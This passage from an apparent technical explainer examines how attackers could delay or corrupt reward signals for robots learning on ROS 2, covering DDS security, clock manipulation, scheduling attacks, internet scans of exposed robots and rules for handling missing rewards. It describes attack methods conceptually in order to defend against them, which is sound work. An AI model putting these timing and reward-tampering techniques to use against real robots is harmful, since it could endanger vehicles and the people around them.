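ROS 2 sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a communication standard in which programs publish data on named topics and others subscribe to them. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), ROS 2's security extension, SROS2, follows version 1.1 of the DDS Security standard, which provides authentication, access control, encryption, logging and data tagging. These features let a learner confirm who sent a reward and let the operator decide which programs may publish on the reward topic.

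The operator has to switch this protection on. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* that ROS does not enforce strong authentication or encryption by default, and that driving software such as Autoware commonly runs without them. Without these protections, an attacker's program can record sensor messages and republish them later with new time stamps.

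Flaws in the underlying software can also weaken the protection. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports vulnerabilities in the six most common DDS implementations, which led to 13 new entries in the public register of security flaws. One of the flaws was in the DDS standard itself.

Even perfect message security does not ensure that rewards arrive on time. A message that arrives 400 milliseconds late still has a valid signature, and a compromised scheduler can delay the reward's calculation before there is any message to secure. Encryption might stop an attacker on the network from identifying high rewards and delaying only those, but random delays were enough to ruin learning in the Atari experiments.

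### Clocks and isolated hardware

Time stamps also depend on the clock that produces them. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) reviews attacks on clocks through hardware, privileged software and networks. An insider could change a clock's speed by pointing a laser at the quartz crystal that drives it. Malicious software with enough privileges could identify the sensors by their regular requests for the time and give each one a different clock.

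Attacks through the network are hard to prevent because delaying a message about the time is enough to make it wrong. Suppose the car asks a server for the time, and messages normally take 10 milliseconds each way. An attacker holds back the reply for 100 milliseconds. The car measures a round trip of 120 milliseconds and assumes that the reply took half of that, or 60, when it took 110. The car's clock is now 50 milliseconds slow, which is a whole step, even though the server's signature is valid. One proposed defence obtains the time over several network paths, but Nasrullah and Anwar note that it does not account for intermediary devices such as home routers.

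If the controller, sensor software and reward program run on one computer, a protected counter that goes up by one with each action avoids this problem. Rewards that combine several sensors may still need synchronised clocks. Shahriar and colleagues tested driving software that combines a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. When the LiDAR data were one frame old, a standard measure of car detection accuracy fell by up to 88.5%. A camera delay of three frames reduced car tracking accuracy by 73%.

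They also carried out the attack on a laboratory vehicle network by forging sensor time stamps, and in an Autoware driving simulation by impersonating a sensor. The effects included collisions and braking for no reason. These attacks affected perception models that were already trained, but a reward program that used the same mismatched data could also calculate a wrong reward, and a correct step identifier would not fix the error.

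Isolated hardware can protect the counter and the signing keys. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that even the operating system should not be able to read or change. Nasrullah and Anwar criticise existing services that supply trusted time in this way, because only programs inside the environment can use them. To give less trustworthy programs access to these services, designers would have to move them in beside the sensitive code. Isolation also doesn't ensure that a program runs on time if the ordinary scheduler still decides when it runs.

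### Scheduling guarantees

A designer can also try to make sure the reward program always runs on time. Designers can use real-time scheduling theory to calculate the shortest and longest time a task can take to finish, given the other tasks on the same processor. *Butterfly Attack* (Mahfouzi, Aminifar and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that exploits an assumption in such calculations. The attacker makes an unimportant task run less often than planned, which changes the timing of an important one.

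Suppose a steering task needs 2 milliseconds of computing but normally waits 3 milliseconds for a radio task with higher priority. A designer who assumes that the radio task always runs on schedule may conclude that steering takes at least 5 milliseconds. If an attacker jams the radio, steering finishes after 2 milliseconds. The timing now varies more than the designer allowed for, which could make the car unstable.

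Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Butterflies?*, propose the simple remedy of assuming from the start that the other tasks may run arbitrarily late. In the example, the designer would then allow for a minimum of 2 milliseconds. The drawback is that some designs then fail the stability check or need more computing power.

Mahfouzi and colleagues demonstrated the attack only in simulation, and Baruah and colleagues largely failed to reproduce it on real vehicles. When they jammed three out of four messages to a small ground vehicle, the vehicle stayed on course, though the average error in its sideways acceleration rose by 6.3%. It also stayed on course when they added a 0.83-millisecond delay, a third of the control period, directly to the control task. On a drone, delaying the GPS task did not significantly affect the timing of control commands, because the software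 sent each command before running that task.

These results are reassuring about steering but provide less evidence about learning. A controller can correct the effect of a late command a few milliseconds later, whereas a misassigned reward stays in the replay buffer. However, delays of about a millisecond would rarely move a reward from one 50-millisecond step to the next.

Other kinds of interference may cause longer delays. *Demo* (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues, 2024) describes how an unimportant, unprivileged task can delay critical tasks by competing for resources that the processor's cores share. A timing guarantee for the reward program has to allow for this competition. It also holds only if the scheduler follows its own rules, so it doesn't protect against the Atari attacker, who has taken over the scheduler.

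| Protection | What it can prevent | What it assumes | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | Forged rewards and identifiers | The operator has switched security on, and the keys are secret | Hold back genuine messages |
| Protected clock or counter | False time stamps or step numbers | The attacker cannot reset or slow it | Postpone the calculation |
| Scheduling guarantee | Delays caused by other tasks | The scheduler is genuine, and the limits on other tasks are correct | Replace the scheduler |
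| Isolated hardware | Tampering with keys, counters and stamping software | The hardware is sound, and only trusted programs run inside | Keep the isolated program from running |

No single protection is enough against a compromised scheduler. A signed identifier attached to each reward at the sensor comes closest, because a reward that would have been misassigned is then only late, but it doesn't stop the scheduler from withholding rewards.

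### Rules for rewards that never arrive

A learner needs a rule for when a step's reward has not arrived by a deadline. It can keep waiting, discard the step's record or stop training.

Discarding records can teach the agent the wrong action even without an attacker. Suppose the car is approaching a junction. If it slows down, its reward is always 0.2. If it keeps its speed, it earns 1 in 90% of cases and −10 in the other 10%, when it narrowly misses another vehicle. Keeping its speed therefore averages 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so slowing down is better.

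Pictures of near misses contain more objects, so the reward program takes longer to process them. Suppose half of these rewards miss the deadline. Out of 100 attempts at keeping its speed, the learner then retains 90 rewards of 1 and five of −10. These average 40/95, or about 0.42, so keeping its speed now looks better than slowing down. An attacker could produce the same effect by overloading the processor whenever a near miss occurs.

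Counting the five gaps, as in the earlier button example, puts the true average between −0.10 and 0.45, so the learner can't yet tell which action is better.

Waiting keeps these records available, but until the rewards arrive, the learner trains on the same biased sample unless it holds back the other records too. Records whose rewards never arrive also accumulate. At 20 steps per second, losing 1% of rewards adds 720 incomplete records per hour.

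Stopping training protects the policy but lets an attacker halt the project by withholding a few rewards. A threshold, such as stopping only when more than 1% of the last 10,000 rewards are missing, makes this harder. But that would permit 100 missing rewards, which could all belong to one rare manoeuvre, so the learner should also count missing rewards separately for each type of situation and action. While training is stopped, the car can keep driving with an earlier policy that its operators have tested.

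Recalculating the missing reward is often a better solution. If the robot stores its signed sensor readings, the operator can run the reward program later on another computer, and needs to discard data only if the reading is missing. Recalculation does not work for rewards that come directly from people, such as a customer's rating that never reached the system.

### Robots exposed to the internet

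Internet scans give some idea of how easily outsiders can reach robots. For *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) searched about 3.7 billion addresses for the original version of ROS, whose designers had deliberately left out security. Three scans between December 2017 and January 2018 found 144, 122 and 102 systems that accepted connections from anyone. Of the 144 systems in the first scan, 19 appeared to be robots with both sensors and motors, and 37 were running only simulations.

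With the owners' permission, DeMarinis and colleagues viewed the camera images of a robot at the University of Washington, made it play sounds and moved its neck. They also found that one of their own robots had been reachable for months because they had forgotten to close a connection after a project. To keep outsiders away, they recommend firewalls, isolated networks or virtual private networks, which admit only authorised computers. These measures do not help once an attacker is inside.

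In *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, Chen, Der and colleagues (2024) repeated the scans between September and November 2023 and found an average of 194 exposed systems, up from 123 in the earlier scans. Most of the increase came from cleaning robots. The share of exposed systems at research institutions fell from about 70% to about 35%.

Chen and colleagues also set up 38 decoy systems to attract attackers. The decoys received over 4,000 data packets in November and December 2023, but the researchers found no malicious scan aimed specifically at ROS. Two months is a short period, and an attacker who already knew a robot's address would have had no reason to contact a decoy.

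Neither project scanned for ROS 2. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* reports over 600 publicly reachable DDS services in 34 countries, found within one month. That count seems to date from around 2021, and DDS is also used outside robotics, so the count does not show how many ROS 2 robots are exposed today.

The scans did not establish whether any of the systems were learning. Access to a robot's messages also does not give an attacker control over its scheduler, although an attacker who can publish false sensor data may not need to delay anything. The exposed simulators could matter for rewards out of proportion to their number, because developers often train agents in simulation before using them in a robot.

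### Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

These scans and demonstrations show that attackers could reach some robots and disturb the timing of some vehicles. None of them involved a learning system's rewards, so they don't show that anyone has damaged a working training run by delaying its rewards.

Such an attack could easily be mistaken for a fault. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference* that competition for shared resources makes timing hard to guarantee on multicore processors, even when nobody intends harm. Sarkar and colleagues expect that a replaced scheduler could go unnoticed for a long time if it did nothing openly malicious. Training also fails for many other reasons, such as a badly chosen learning rate. An ordinary transition does not record when the reward program ran.

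Operators could record when the sensor took each reading, when the reward program finished and when the learner received the result. A long gap between the first two times would suggest a problem with the scheduler or an overloaded processor, and a long gap between the last two would suggest a problem with the network. Operators couldn't tell from these times alone whether someone had caused the delay on purpose.

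Comparing the delays of high and low rewards would not settle whether an attacker caused them either. In the junction example, low rewards arrive late because the pictures are complicated, which looks like a selective attack, and an attacker who delays rewards at random leaves no such pattern.

The damage is easier to find than its cause. An operator who has stored the signed sensor readings can recalculate a sample of rewards and compare them with the training records. If the values differ, the learner has been training on wrong rewards, and the operator can correct the records before knowing whether an attacker was responsible.
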